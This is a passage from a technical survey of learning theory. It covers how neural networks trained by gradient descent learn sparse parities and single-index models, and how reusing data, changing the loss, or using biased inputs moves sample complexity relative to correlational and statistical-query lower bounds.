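For six hidden bits among 100 and τ = 0.01, a learner that makes 596 queries succeeds at most 1% of the time. In principle, a hundred short runs from different initial weights could therefore replace one long run.

A wide network can make many such attempts in parallel. Edelman and colleagues proved this for neurons that start with nonzero weights on only s random inputs. Those inputs include all k relevant bits with probability about (s/d)^k. When they do, the neuron can find the relevant bits from about s^(k−1) examples, because it only has to distinguish them from its other inputs. For d = 1,000, k = 4 and s = 100, about one neuron in 10,000 starts with all the relevant bits, and it needs on the order of a million examples instead of a billion. The sample size in the theorem has an extra factor of about d², which Edelman and colleagues say would be removed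 by truncating the gradients.

The experiments comprised some 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons, datasets from 100 to a million examples, and repeated passes over the data. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed less data and took fewer steps. This was also true with ordinary dense initial weights, which the theorem does not cover. Statistical bounds based on a model's capacity predict that wider networks need more data, because they can memorise more.

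Training on larger datasets sometimes took longer or failed more often. With barely enough data, networks often fitted the training set long before they predicted new examples correctly, a delay known as grokking. The benefits of width and sparse initial weights partly carried over to 16 classification tasks on real tabular data, where these networks sometimes outperformed tuned random forests.

### Two proofs that match the predicted sample size

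For k = 2, the leap conjecture predicts that SGD needs about d examples, while kernel methods need about d². Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary minibatch SGD needs only about d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random initial weights, with both layers trained together on the logistic loss, a setup closer to standard practice than that of most earlier proofs.

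Training has two phases. In the first, the network's output is so small that the neurons barely affect one another. For the label −x₁x₂, neurons with a positive output weight grow along the direction x₁ − x₂, and those with a negative one grow along x₁ + x₂. Many neurons grow exponentially, so this growth takes a number of steps proportional to log d. In the second phase, neurons aligned with these directions develop larger output weights, which makes them grow even faster. They come to dominate the network even if they are a small fraction of it. This feedback depends on training both layers at once.

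Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a more specialised method, based on sign SGD, learns k-sparse parities for general k from d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Sign SGD replaces each gradient entry with its sign, +1 or −1, and their version also sets small entries to 0. The network has about 2^k neurons with activation z^k, initial weights of ±1 and fixed output weights. It trains for a number of steps proportional to log d.

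A neuron's derivative with respect to weight j is, apart from its output weight, the average of

k(w·x)^(k−1) y x_j.

For a relevant bit, y x_j is a product of k − 1 bits. This product appears in the expansion of (w·x)^(k−1), so the average gradient is k! in size. For an irrelevant bit, y x_j is a product of k + 1 bits, which is too many to appear in the expansion, so the average gradient is exactly zero. But on a single example, (w·x)^(k−1) is typically of size d^((k−1)/2), so averaging out the fluctuations takes about d^(k−1) examples. Taking signs gives every relevant weight an update of the same size, and setting small entries to zero removes the updates to irrelevant weights. Weight decay erases the initial values of the irrelevant weights.

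### How d^(k−1) examples satisfy a bound of d^k

Kou and colleagues describe their result as matching the SQ lower bound, which is of order d^k. The two exponents differ because the bound applies to the product of queries and examples per query, as with the six-bit parities earlier. For online SGD this product is PT × b = Pn, the number of parameters times the total number of examples. A network with a fixed number of neurons has about d weights, so the bound becomes n ≥ d^(k−1).

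The table compares the proofs, ignoring logarithms, the target error and factors that depend only on k.

| Proof | Neurons | Examples | Weights × examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | fixed | d^(k+1) | d^(k+2) |
| Edelman and colleagues, s inputs per neuron | (d/s)^k | s^(k−1)d² | d^(k+3)/s |
| Glasgow, k = 2 | at least polylogarithmic in d | d | d² |
| Kou and colleagues | fixed | d^(k−1) | d^k |

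For larger networks the bound is weaker, and it would allow one with d^(k/2) weights to use only d^(k/2) examples.

The match also holds only for the power of d. For d = 100 and k = 4, a network with 16 neurons makes 32,000 queries in 20 steps. The counting lemma then requires only about 60 examples per query, while d^(k−1) is a million. Most of this difference comes from factors such as k! and 2^k, which the match ignores.

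### Biased inputs

The hardness of parities depends on the input distribution as well as on the labels. With uniform inputs, the label x₁x₂x₃x₄ has zero correlation with every single bit. Now suppose each input bit is +1 with probability 0.75, so that its average is 0.5. Since x₁² = 1,

E[y x₁] = E[x₂x₃x₄] = 0.5³ = 0.125.

For an irrelevant bit, E[y x₅] is 0.5⁴ × 0.5, or about 0.031, simply because both averages are nonzero. Subtracting the bit's own average removes this effect:

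E[y(x₁ − 0.5)] = 0.125 − 0.5 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.094, and E[y(x₅ − 0.5)] = 0.

A learner can now test each bit separately. With d = 100, it can reliably pick out the four relevant bits from a few thousand examples, while the methods above need on the order of d³, or a million, when the inputs are uniform.

For k bits with average μ, the correlation is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²), which does not depend on d. With μ = 0.5 and k = log₂ d, it equals 1.5/d, so a polynomial number of examples still suffices. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves a learning guarantee for parities of this size (log n bits in the paper's notation) under most distributions with independent bits.

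*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) used a stronger bias. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the relevant bits are all +1 or all −1. For odd k, the label on those inputs equals each relevant bit, so every relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label, and every other bit has none. The first gradient step therefore finds the subset, and further training fits the parity. By contrast, a linear predictor on fixed features needs either the number of features or the size of the weights to grow exponentially with k. The assumption is strong, though, because any two relevant bits also have a correlation of ½ with each other, so a learner could find the subset without the labels.

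*Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) makes a milder assumption, that the bits are independent and each has an average drawn at random between −η and η. For constant k and η, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time then learns any function of k bits, with high probability, from about d² examples. The averages have to be random because any fixed choice leaves some functions hard. If every bit has average 0.5, for example, the product of (x_i − 0.5) over four bits has zero correlation with each x_i − 0.5. Such functions are rare, and a small change in the averages makes them easier to learn. But the signal can shrink like η^(k−1), so learning is still hard when the bias is small or the subset is large.

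Their experiment trained both layers together on the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆. With uniform inputs, the error had the long plateaus that the leap theory predicts. As η rose to 0.5, the plateaus disappeared and training time grew more slowly with d.

The same idea applies to single-index models. If the Gaussian inputs have a random mean, the learner in effect sees the link function g(z + μ) for some random shift μ. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, the average of g(z + μ)z is 3μ², so the information exponent falls from 3 to 1. In Cornacchia and colleagues' result, a learner that knows the link function and can first train on shifted inputs needs only about d log² d examples for a broad class of link functions.

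### Initial weights for parities of almost all bits

When the parity includes all d bits, there is only one possible target. An SQ learner can output it without making any queries, so the counting argument gives no lower bound. Yet ordinary networks often fail on this task. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) showed that whether they succeed depends on the initial weights.

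Suppose a neuron's weights are all ±1. Then w·x equals d minus twice the number of positions where w and x differ. Whether that number is even or odd determines the label, up to a fixed sign. For d = 4 and weights of 1, the possible sums 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 have labels +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. The average of y·max(0, w·x) over the 16 inputs is (4 − 4 × 2)/16 = −0.25. For d = 50, the corresponding average still has a magnitude of about 0.06. One gradient step on the output weights of about d⁴ such ReLU neurons is enough to learn the parity perfectly.

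With Gaussian weights, flipping different bits changes the sum by different amounts, so the sum no longer reveals whether the number of differences is even or odd. The correlation becomes exponentially small in d, and gradient descent with a little added noise fails (a later section covers this lower bound).

The successful case is sensitive to the initial weights. Abbe and colleagues proved that the network still learns after random changes of order 1/d to the ±1 weights, but not after sufficiently large changes whose size does not depend on d. In experiments with a four-layer network, changes of size 0.1 or 0.2 still allowed some learning at d = 50, but not on longer inputs. The network also failed to learn when its initial weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. An SQ bound can therefore greatly understate the resources needed to train an ordinary network.

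### Labels for intermediate steps

Providing more labels can also create a detectable correlation. For a parity of eight bits among 100, the final label is uncorrelated with every product of fewer than eight bits, and there are about 186 billion possible subsets. Suppose the eight relevant bits are split into four pairs, and the training data also include the product of each pair and the two products formed by pairing those four results. Each label, including the final one, is then perfectly correlated with the product of two values the learner already has, so the learner can find the parity in seven steps by checking about 37,000 pairs in total.

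Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that SGD can learn a parity of d/2 bits in a polynomial number of updates when the training data includes labels for the intermediate results. A recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, reads the d bits and then predicts each intermediate result before the final answer. During training it receives the correct earlier results, a practice called teacher forcing. At test time it relies on its own predictions, but the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the individual steps. The theorem extends to every function computable in polynomial time, given enough intermediate labels.

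Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, obtained a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer that uses chain of thought, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Its attention layer computes a weighted average of earlier values, and a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(±1) = 1 turns the average of two bits into their product. The transformer only has to learn which two positions to attend to.

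The intermediate labels help because they make the gradient differ between relevant and irrelevant bits. Near zero, φ is approximately quadratic, so the gradient for position j contains the average of the product of the label, x_j and z, where z is the current weighted average. If attention starts out uniform over 100 bits and the label is x₁x₄, this product averages 0.01 for j = 1 or 4 and zero for every other position. If the label is the full eight-bit parity, it averages zero for every position. With teacher forcing, one gradient update is enough to learn the whole chain. Without it, the number of updates needed grows logarithmically, and the transformer also needs additional data to check its intermediate steps.

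Kim and Suzuki also proved that, without intermediate labels, a gradient method limited to polynomially many steps can fail when k is proportional to d, even with an exponentially large sample. The result requires an adversary to choose the error in the gradient, though that error may be exponentially small. They note that Wies and colleagues stated an earlier version for any error of that size, which the proof does not support.

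Only someone who already knows the hidden subset can write intermediate labels, so these labels move part of the search from the learner to whoever prepares the data.

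## Reusing data and changing the loss: how ordinary training escapes the correlational bound, 2024

When labels are real-valued, rather than ±1 as in parities, correlational queries can be much weaker than general ones. Three papers in 2024 showed that gradient descent can beat the correlational bound by taking two steps on the same data, although many papers had treated the bound as a limit on all squared-loss training. Reusing data this way reduces the number of examples needed for polynomial single-index targets to nearly d, whatever the information exponent ℓ*. A fourth paper showed that changing the loss can have a similar effect.

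### The second step on the same example

Take one neuron f(x) = σ(w·x) with a smooth activation σ, and write s for w·x. Use the loss −y f(x), which gives nearly the same gradients as the squared loss while the network's output is small. One step on the example (x, y) changes the weights to

w + ηyσ′(s)x.

The neuron's weighted sum on this example is now s + η|x|²yσ′(s). In d dimensions |x|² is close to d, so a learning rate of η = c/d moves the sum by about cyσ′(s), which doesn't shrink as d grows. A second step on the same example then adds η times

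yσ′(s + cyσ′(s)) x ≈ [yσ′(s) + cy²σ′(s)σ″(s)] x.

The first term in the brackets is the usual correlational one. The second contains y², which never appears in a population gradient of the squared loss. The next term in the expansion is ½c²y³σ′(s)²σ‴(s), and later terms contain higher powers of the label.

Using a fresh example (x′, y′) in the second step would not have this effect. The first step shifts the weighted sum on x′ by ηyσ′(s)(x·x′), which is only about c/√d because two independent Gaussian inputs have an inner product of about √d. The shift also depends on the old label y rather than y′, so the new gradient is still proportional to y′.

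ReLU neurons have no useful second derivative, but the label still enters the second gradient nonlinearly. If the neuron is active on x and cy is below −s, the first step switches it off for that example, so the example's second gradient is zero. The second step therefore omits examples whose labels are sufficiently negative.

### What the square of a label reveals

Let z = u·x and y = h_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6. The label has no correlation with z or z² − 1, which is why online SGD finds this target hard. Its square is

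y² = (z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 9z²)/6.

The averages of z², z⁴, z⁶ and z⁸ are 1, 3, 15 and 105, so y² has average 1 and y²z² has average (105 − 90 + 27)/6 = 7. So E[y²(z² − 1)] = 6, and squaring y lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2. Cubing y lowers it to 1, because E[y³z] = 9√6, or about 22.

For h_4 the corresponding average E[y²(z² − 1)] is 8, so squaring the label lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. No transformation of the label can lower it to 1, because the label is the same for z and −z, so any function of it is uncorrelated with z.

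These exponents determine how strongly the second step pulls the neuron towards u. Near a random start, the alignment m = u·w is about 1/√d. For h_4, the ordinary gradient gives a signal of about m³, while the y² term gives one of about m. With d = 1,000, the two signals are about 0.00003 and 0.03, ignoring constants. For h_3, the y³ term gives a signal that doesn't depend on m.

Other researchers had already transformed labels deliberately. Lee and colleagues credit Marco Mondelli and Andrea Montanari, who preprocessed the labels in phase retrieval in 2018, and Chen and Meka, whose 2020 algorithm for polynomials applies a threshold to the labels. Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering u from measurements that hide the sign of u·x.

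The target h_3 shows why a threshold works. Its magnitude exceeds 0.82 only when |z| is above 2, which happens for about 4.6% of examples. Among these, z² averages about 5.7, while the squared component in any perpendicular direction still averages 1. A learner can therefore keep only the examples with large labels and find u as the direction in which their inputs vary most. This works for every nonconstant polynomial link function, since sufficiently large labels occur only when |z| is large.

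*Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) compares the resulting sample size of about d with d^(ℓ*/2) for the correlational bound and d^(ℓ*−1) for gradient-based training. Gradient descent with reused data produces a transformation by itself, whereas Chen and Meka's learner applies one before it starts.

### Two steps on one batch

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) were the first of the three to prove a gain, in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. They train the first layer with the squared loss on a single batch of n examples, where n is a fixed multiple of d. They keep the output weights fixed, and the network initially outputs zero.

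The other examples in a batch also shift each example's weighted sum. Their contributions have random signs and add up to about √(n/d) times the example's own contribution. With n = 3d, this noise is about 1.7 times as large as the part that depends on the example's own label. Since both have constant size, the label still has a detectable effect on the next gradient. Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress because the first step can store information about individual labels while the weights remain uncorrelated with u.

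They prove that two steps are enough to find every hidden direction that correlates with some polynomial function of the label. The activation must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and all its derivatives at zero must be nonzero. Finding a direction means reaching an alignment with it that doesn't shrink as d grows. About d more examples are then enough to fit the target.

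The result disproves the 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could reduce the sample size only to d^(Leap/2). For h_3, that conjecture gives d^1.5 examples, but two steps on a batch of order d are enough to find the direction.

The theorem also shows that if no analytic function of the label correlates linearly with any hidden direction, then no fixed number of steps on a batch of order d finds any of those directions. This rules out even functions such as h_4 and less obvious targets such as the product x₁x₂x₃. Flipping the signs of x₁ and x₂ together leaves the product unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with x₁ alone.

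In simulations with d = 5,000, a single ReLU neuron was trained on batches of 15,000 examples. For the target h_3, its alignment became clearly nonzero at the second step when it reused the same batch, but stayed near zero in one-pass training, which used a new batch at each step and so saw more data. For h_4, neither method made progress in the few steps simulated.

### Two steps on each example

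For even targets, the y² term gives a signal proportional to the alignment m, as in online SGD with ℓ* = 2. The alignment must therefore again double about ½ log₂ d times, which no fixed number of steps on a batch of order d can achieve.

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) therefore analysed a longer process in *Repetita Iuvant*. For each example, the learner takes a trial step of size ρ, computes the gradient on the same example at the trial weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Optimisation researchers call this the extragradient method. The learner then discards the example.

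The main theorem covers one neuron with weights of length 1. With ρ of order 1/d, the neuron finds u from about d examples if the link function is a polynomial that isn't even, and from about d log² d if it is even. For h_4 in 1,000 dimensions, d log² d is about 48,000, compared with a million for the correlational bound, ignoring constants. A single neuron succeeds with probability about one half, depending on its random start, so a small group of neurons is enough. The activation's derivatives must satisfy some conditions, which hold for almost every bias if the activation is analytic and not a polynomial.

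The experiments used ReLU activations, which are not analytic at zero, and the results agreed with the theory. The extragradient method learned h_3 in about d steps and h_4 in about d log d, while ordinary online SGD needed about d² and d³.

The method also learned all three directions of x₁x₂x₃ in about d log d steps. Squaring this label gives x₁²x₂²x₃², whose average product with x₁² − 1 is 2, so each coordinate becomes detectable. Reusing data gives no such advantage for sign(x₁x₂x₃), because the label is ±1 and its square is always 1. Adding h_4(x₁) to this sign function makes it learnable again, because h_4(x₁) reveals x₁, which makes the remaining directions easier to find. Online SGD can't learn the directions in stages this way, because it finds neither term easily.

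Lee and colleagues obtained a guarantee for the whole network, including its final test error. Their algorithm draws a new minibatch after every two steps on the first layer. Once the neurons have aligned with u, it trains the output weights on separate data. For a polynomial link function and a target error ε, it needs about

d/ε² + 1/ε⁸

examples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree. The width needs to be only about 1/ε, up to similar factors.

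The proof must ensure that the update retains some useful power of the label. Lee and colleagues show that for every polynomial of a given degree, some power below a fixed limit lowers the information exponent to 2 or less. If that power is I, its term in the update is proportional to c^I, where c is again d times the learning rate. Rescaling the weights to length 1 causes an error proportional to c². For I above 2, a smaller learning rate therefore makes the signal weaker relative to the error. To avoid this, the algorithm takes both steps at the larger rate, then moves the weights only a small fraction of the way to the result. This multiplies the signal by that fraction and the error by its square.

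| Paper | Use of the data | Examples for a polynomial link | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dandi and colleagues | two steps on one batch | order d, if not even | alignment with u |
| Arnaboldi and colleagues | two gradients per example | d, or d log² d if even | alignment with u |
| Lee and colleagues | two steps per minibatch | d times logarithmic factors | small test error |

### Queries defined by the loss

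Reusing data puts the label inside a nonlinear function, and some losses already do this in the first gradient. For any loss ℓ(f(x), y), the gradient is the average of ℓ′(f(x), y)∇f(x), where ℓ′ is the derivative with respect to the prediction. The label enters the gradient only through ℓ′.

Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, used this observation to define differentiable learning queries, a family of query models, one for each loss. At each query the learner chooses any differentiable model and receives the average derivative of the loss with respect to one parameter, to within a tolerance.

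Suppose the model predicts v on some input. With the squared loss, the derivative is proportional to v − y, so changing v changes only the term without the label, and the learner never gets more than a multiple of y. With the absolute loss, the derivative sign(v − y) is a step function of y located at v, and the learner can move the step anywhere by changing v. The difference between two steps shows whether y lies between their locations, and sums of steps can approximate essentially any function of the label the learner needs.

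Joshi and colleagues worked out the consequences for labels that depend on a few unknown coordinates out of d, when the coordinates are independent and have the same distribution. The number of queries divided by τ² must be of order d^k, where k is a version of the leap that depends on which groups of coordinates correlate with some function of the label that the loss provides. For the squared loss, k is the same as for correlational queries. For the absolute and hinge losses, it always equals the value for general statistical queries, as it does for the exponential loss e^(−vy) if the labels are bounded. But for some combinations of loss and target, the queries are weaker than correlational ones.

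Their example is a function of four hidden bits:

y = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄.

This label has zero correlation with any single bit or pair of bits, so a correlational learner must search through triples. With d = 100, there are 161,700 of them.

Now consider the absolute loss with an initial prediction of 0, so that the gradient contains the label only through sign(y). Of the 16 settings of the four bits, five give a positive label: the one with all bits equal to +1, and the four with exactly one +1. Reversing all the bits gives the five settings with a negative label. Counting them shows that

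E[sign(y) z₁] = −1/8,

and the other three hidden bits have the same correlation by symmetry. For a bit outside the hidden set the average is zero. A thousand examples estimate each of these averages to within about 0.03, which is enough to separate the relevant bits from the others.

Joshi and colleagues trained a two-layer network by online SGD on a version of this target with random coefficients, using d = 100, 300 and 500 input bits. The number of training steps grew in proportion to d with the absolute loss, and also with the squared loss plus |v − y|³. With the squared loss alone, it grew faster than d. Their theorem about the network's final error assumes an analytic loss and layer-by-layer training, so the evidence about networks trained with the absolute loss comes mainly from this experiment.

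The same framework gives another way to understand data reuse, since two squared-loss steps on the same example resemble one step with a different loss, whose derivative is nonlinear in y. Joshi and colleagues expect ordinary networks trained with several passes over the data to escape the correlational limit but remain within general statistical queries.

### What the correlational bound still covers

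The correlational lower bounds still hold for their oracle. As a guide to SGD, they apply to one-pass training with the squared loss, where each example supplies one gradient at weights that don't depend on it. The lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues for online SGD also holds, because it comes from a direct analysis of that algorithm. Multi-pass training and training with another loss fall outside the correlational model, so the correlational bounds alone no longer justify claiming that they need d^(ℓ*/2) examples.

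Tsiolis and colleagues proved that the benefit of reusing a batch depends on the learning rate of the first step, so leaving the model doesn't guarantee an improvement. For h_4, the y² term adds a signal of about ηd·m to the original m³. With d = 1,000 and η = 1/d, this gives the thousandfold gain described above. With η = 1/d², the rate that suits online SGD on this target, both signals are about 0.00003 and reuse gains almost nothing. As the learning rate falls, the required number of examples rises back to d^(ℓ*−1).

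They also found a way to obtain y² while using each example only once per layer. The learner first updates the output weights with a large learning rate, which changes each weight in proportion to yσ(s). The first-layer gradient is proportional to both the label and the output weight, so it then contains y²σ(s)σ′(s). If squaring the link function lowers its information exponent to 1 or 2, nearly d examples are enough. An exact statement of the correlational limit must therefore assume that all layers compute their gradients at the same weights.

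### How closely this resembles ordinary training

Practitioners rarely take two consecutive steps on each example and then discard it. The closest common methods are lookahead optimisers and sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes the gradient after a small step in the direction that increases the loss. The proofs also use modified networks. Both Lee et al. and Arnaboldi et al. keep the weights at length 1, and Lee et al. also give each neuron its own random polynomial activation.

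Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the same mechanism to operate across epochs. The first step on x stores information about y along the direction of x. Later examples are nearly perpendicular to x, so training on them should leave most of that information intact until x is used again. Real datasets also contain near-duplicates, which could cause some reuse even in a single pass.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this expectation. They trained an ordinary network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on h_3(u·x) with the squared loss, without the special activations or paired steps of their theorem. With 16,384 steps of plain gradient descent on one fixed sample, the network reached a low test error using a sample size roughly proportional to d. Online SGD with minibatches of 8 failed to find the direction u even with more than d² examples.

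Theory has since moved closer to such training. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, exactly described standard minibatch SGD that repeatedly samples from a fixed dataset for a fixed number of epochs, with n proportional to d and batches much smaller than n. Near the start of training, whether SGD can find the hidden directions from this much data depends on the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the label, not on the original label's exponent. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reports the same contrast in networks with width proportional to d. With suitable step sizes, a second step on the same batch aligned the weights with the hidden direction of an h_3 target, while a second step on a fresh batch never did.

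Very small learning rates are less well understood. Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow on a fixed sample (the limit of infinitely small steps) to benefit too, because the influence of each label can build up over time. But Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best guarantees known for full-batch gradient flow still depend on ℓ*.

Reuse may also help in ways that label transformations can't explain. An even target such as (u·x)² has information exponent 2, and no transformation lowers it. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) still finds an advantage for training on the full sample. Two steps per example are too few to explain this advantage, so the analysis has to follow many passes over the data.

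Using powers of the label doesn't make parities easier to learn, but using related successive examples can. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies SGD on inputs from a random walk, where each input differs slightly from the one before. If flipping a single bit changes the label, that bit must belong to the hidden subset, so two neighbouring examples can reveal information that is hard to get from independent uniform examples.

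## The bound for all statistical queries: the generative exponent, 2024 to 2026

Reusing data or changing the loss beats the correlational bound by effectively transforming the label. In 2024 Damian and colleagues worked out how much any such transformation can help in single-index models with Gaussian inputs. The limit depends on the generative exponent k*, which plays the same role for general statistical queries as the information exponent ℓ* does for correlational ones. For some targets k* is much smaller than ℓ*, but for others the two are equal and no transformation helps.

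### Averages among examples with the same label

Write z = u·x for the input's component along the hidden direction. The information exponent depends on the averages E[y h_k(z)]. The generative exponent depends on conditional averages,

ζ_k(y) = E[h_k(z) | y],

which average h_k(z) over all examples that share the label y. If the label carried no information about z, these would be zero for every k ≥ 1. The generative exponent is the lowest k ≥ 1 for which λ_k² = E[ζ_k(y)²] is positive.

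This is also the smallest information exponent that any label transformation can produce. For any function T, averaging first over examples with the same label gives

E[T(y)h_k(z)] = E[T(y)ζ_k(y)].

If ζ_k is zero, this correlation is zero for every T. At degree k*, choosing T = ζ_k* gives a correlation of λ_k*², which is positive. So k* never exceeds ℓ*, and no further processing of the labels, even random processing, can lower k*. For labels of ±1 the two exponents are equal, because every function of such a label has the form a + by.

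The earlier examples of h_3 and h_4 are typical of polynomial link functions: k* is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others.

The gap between the exponents can be infinite. If y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, then ℓ* is infinite but k* = 2, for the same reason as in the earlier example, where the input was multiplied by a random sign.

### A target that no transformation makes easier

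The link function g(z) = z² exp(−z²) has ℓ* = 4, like h_4, but its generative exponent is also 4. As z² increases, g rises from 0 to a maximum of about 0.37 at z² = 1 and then falls, so each label between 0 and the maximum is compatible with two values of z². Given y = 0.3, z² is 0.489 with probability 0.605 and 1.781 with probability 0.395, so its average is exactly 1, the same as without the label.

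This happens for every label because the probability of each value given y is proportional to the Gaussian density of z divided by the steepness of g. For this function, that ratio is proportional to 1/|z² − 1|, so the two values' contributions to E[z² − 1 | y] cancel. The odd degrees vanish by symmetry, so the distribution of z given y first differs from the standard Gaussian at degree four. Given y = 0.3, the average of z⁴ is about 1.40, compared with 3 for the standard Gaussian.

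Damian and colleagues proved that smooth, bounded link functions exist with every generative exponent k*. Because k* depends only on which values of z share a label, the proof constructs these sets of values. For the first label, it uses a finite set of points, taken from numerical integration theory, over which the weighted averages of the low-degree Hermite polynomials are zero. It then moves the points as the label changes, using a differential equation that keeps these averages at zero.

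### The lower bound

To bound all statistical queries, Damian and colleagues compare each candidate direction with a reference distribution in which the labels have the right frequencies but are independent of the inputs. The density for direction u, divided by the reference density, is 1 + Σ ζ_k(y)h_k(u·x), where the sum starts at k = 1. For two directions u and v, subtracting 1 from each ratio, multiplying the results and averaging under the reference gives

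χ²(u, v) = Σ λ_k² (u·v)^k, summed over k ≥ k*.

Feldman and colleagues' statistical dimension uses this chi-square correlation. The correlational bound uses a similar series, Σ α_k² (u·v)^k, where α_k is the coefficient of h_k in g and the sum starts at ℓ*. α_k measures how strongly the label itself correlates with h_k(z), while λ_k allows for every function of the label. For h_4 in 1,000 dimensions, where two random directions overlap by about 0.03, the correlational series is about 10⁻⁶, while the chi-square series starts with (u·v)², about 10⁻³.

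The rest is the counting argument. There are enormous families of directions whose overlaps are all of order 1/√d, so their chi-square correlations are of order d^(−k*/2). A learner that makes d^a queries to VSTAT(n), and finds a direction clearly better than a random guess, must have

n ≥ (c/λ_k*²)(d/a²)^(k*/2),

where c depends only on k*. With polynomially many queries, n must therefore be at least of order d^(k*/2). Unlike the 2022 correlational bound, this one loses no factors of log d, because the proof uses a more efficient packing of directions.

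The argument requires each candidate's correlation with itself, the sum of all λ_k², to be finite. For a noiseless real-valued label this sum is infinite, so the argument does not rule out the "cheating" algorithms described earlier. If the link function is bounded, adding Gaussian noise to the label makes the sum finite without changing k*.

The bound strictly concerns detection, the task of telling whether the labels depend on the inputs at all. Finding the direction u could be harder for an SQ algorithm. Rishabh Dudeja and Daniel Hsu showed that this happens in tensor PCA, where the SQ requirement is larger for estimation than for detection by a factor of d. Damian and colleagues leave open whether such a gap exists for single-index models, but say it would be an artefact of the oracle, because an actual algorithm finds u from about d^(k*/2) examples.

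They also proved a counterpart for low-degree polynomials. If n is smaller than d^(k*/2) by a factor of some power of d, no polynomial of degree up to about log² d can distinguish the data from the reference. For polynomials of higher degree D, the threshold is lower by a factor proportional to D^(k*/2 − 1). When k* = 4, doubling D halves the threshold but squares the running time, which is about d^D. This is also the best known tradeoff for tensor PCA.

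### A matching algorithm

The algorithm that attains the bound replaces each label with T(y), where T is a bounded version of ζ_k*. It then applies the partial-trace method, which earlier work had used with the original labels. For k* = 4, this means averaging the matrix

T(y)[(|x|² − d − 4)xxᵀ − (|x|² − d − 2)I]

over the sample, where I is the identity matrix. The population average is a multiple of uuᵀ, so the leading eigenvector estimates u. A few rounds of power iteration on fresh examples then refine the estimate.

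For z² exp(−z²), the label itself can serve as T(y), and the multiple is about −0.26. Each matrix entry has a sampling error of order √(d/n). In a d × d matrix, errors of this size produce eigenvalues of order d/√n, so the signal becomes visible once n exceeds a constant times d².

Damian and colleagues derive that constant for even k* above 2. For this target, their formula gives about 0.5d² examples, or 500,000 in 1,000 dimensions, if the learner subtracts the mean from the labels. The proof covers the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. But in simulations with d = 4,096 and the best label transformation, the leading eigenvector began to align with u at the predicted sample size.

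The learner doesn't need to be given the link function. Under a mild condition, a random polynomial of the label correlates with ζ_k* well enough to replace it. The learner can also try each value of k* in turn and keep the direction that fits held-out data best.

The table compares two targets with the same information exponent at d = 1,000. It leaves out all constants and logarithms.

| Examples needed | h_4(u·x), k* = 2 | z² exp(−z²), k* = 4 |
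|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD, d^(ℓ*−1) | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Correlational bound, d^(ℓ*/2) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| General SQ bound, d^max(1, k*/2) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| With unlimited computation, d | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For h_4, general queries remove the whole gap between the correlational bound and the information-theoretic minimum. For z² exp(−z²) they remove none of it, and the known method that needs only about d examples is an intractable search over directions. (Lattice methods remain an exception for some nearly noiseless periodic targets.)

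These rates assume a fixed amount of label noise. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) studies how the required sample size grows as the signal weakens. It focuses on k* = 2 but predicts a sample size of about d^(k*/2) / SNR^β in general, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and β is the lowest power of the link function that correlates with h_k*(z). Halving the signal-to-noise ratio would then double the required sample size for z² exp(−z²), where β = 1, and quadruple it for h_4, where β = 2. The prediction has not yet been proved for k* above 2.

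### Symmetric inputs that are not Gaussian

Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, extended the theory to every input distribution that is the same in all directions. They separate each input into its length and direction, and replace Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics, their counterparts on the sphere. The quantity s_ℓ measures how strongly the label and the input's length together inform the learner about u at degree ℓ. Apart from a correction at degree one, a learner working at degree ℓ needs about d^(ℓ/2)/s_ℓ examples and d^ℓ/s_ℓ operations, and it may use whichever degree minimizes the examples or operations needed. The bound on examples comes from low-degree polynomials, and the bound on operations comes from statistical queries, taking the number of queries divided by τ² as the running time.

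With Gaussian inputs and k* above 1, the best degree for both purposes is always 1 or 2, however large k* is. For example, the matrix for k* = 4 uses only the degree-2 products x_ix_j, but weights them by |x|² − d − 4. The length of a Gaussian input carries no information about u and is nearly constant, but its small deviations from √d make the signal detectable.

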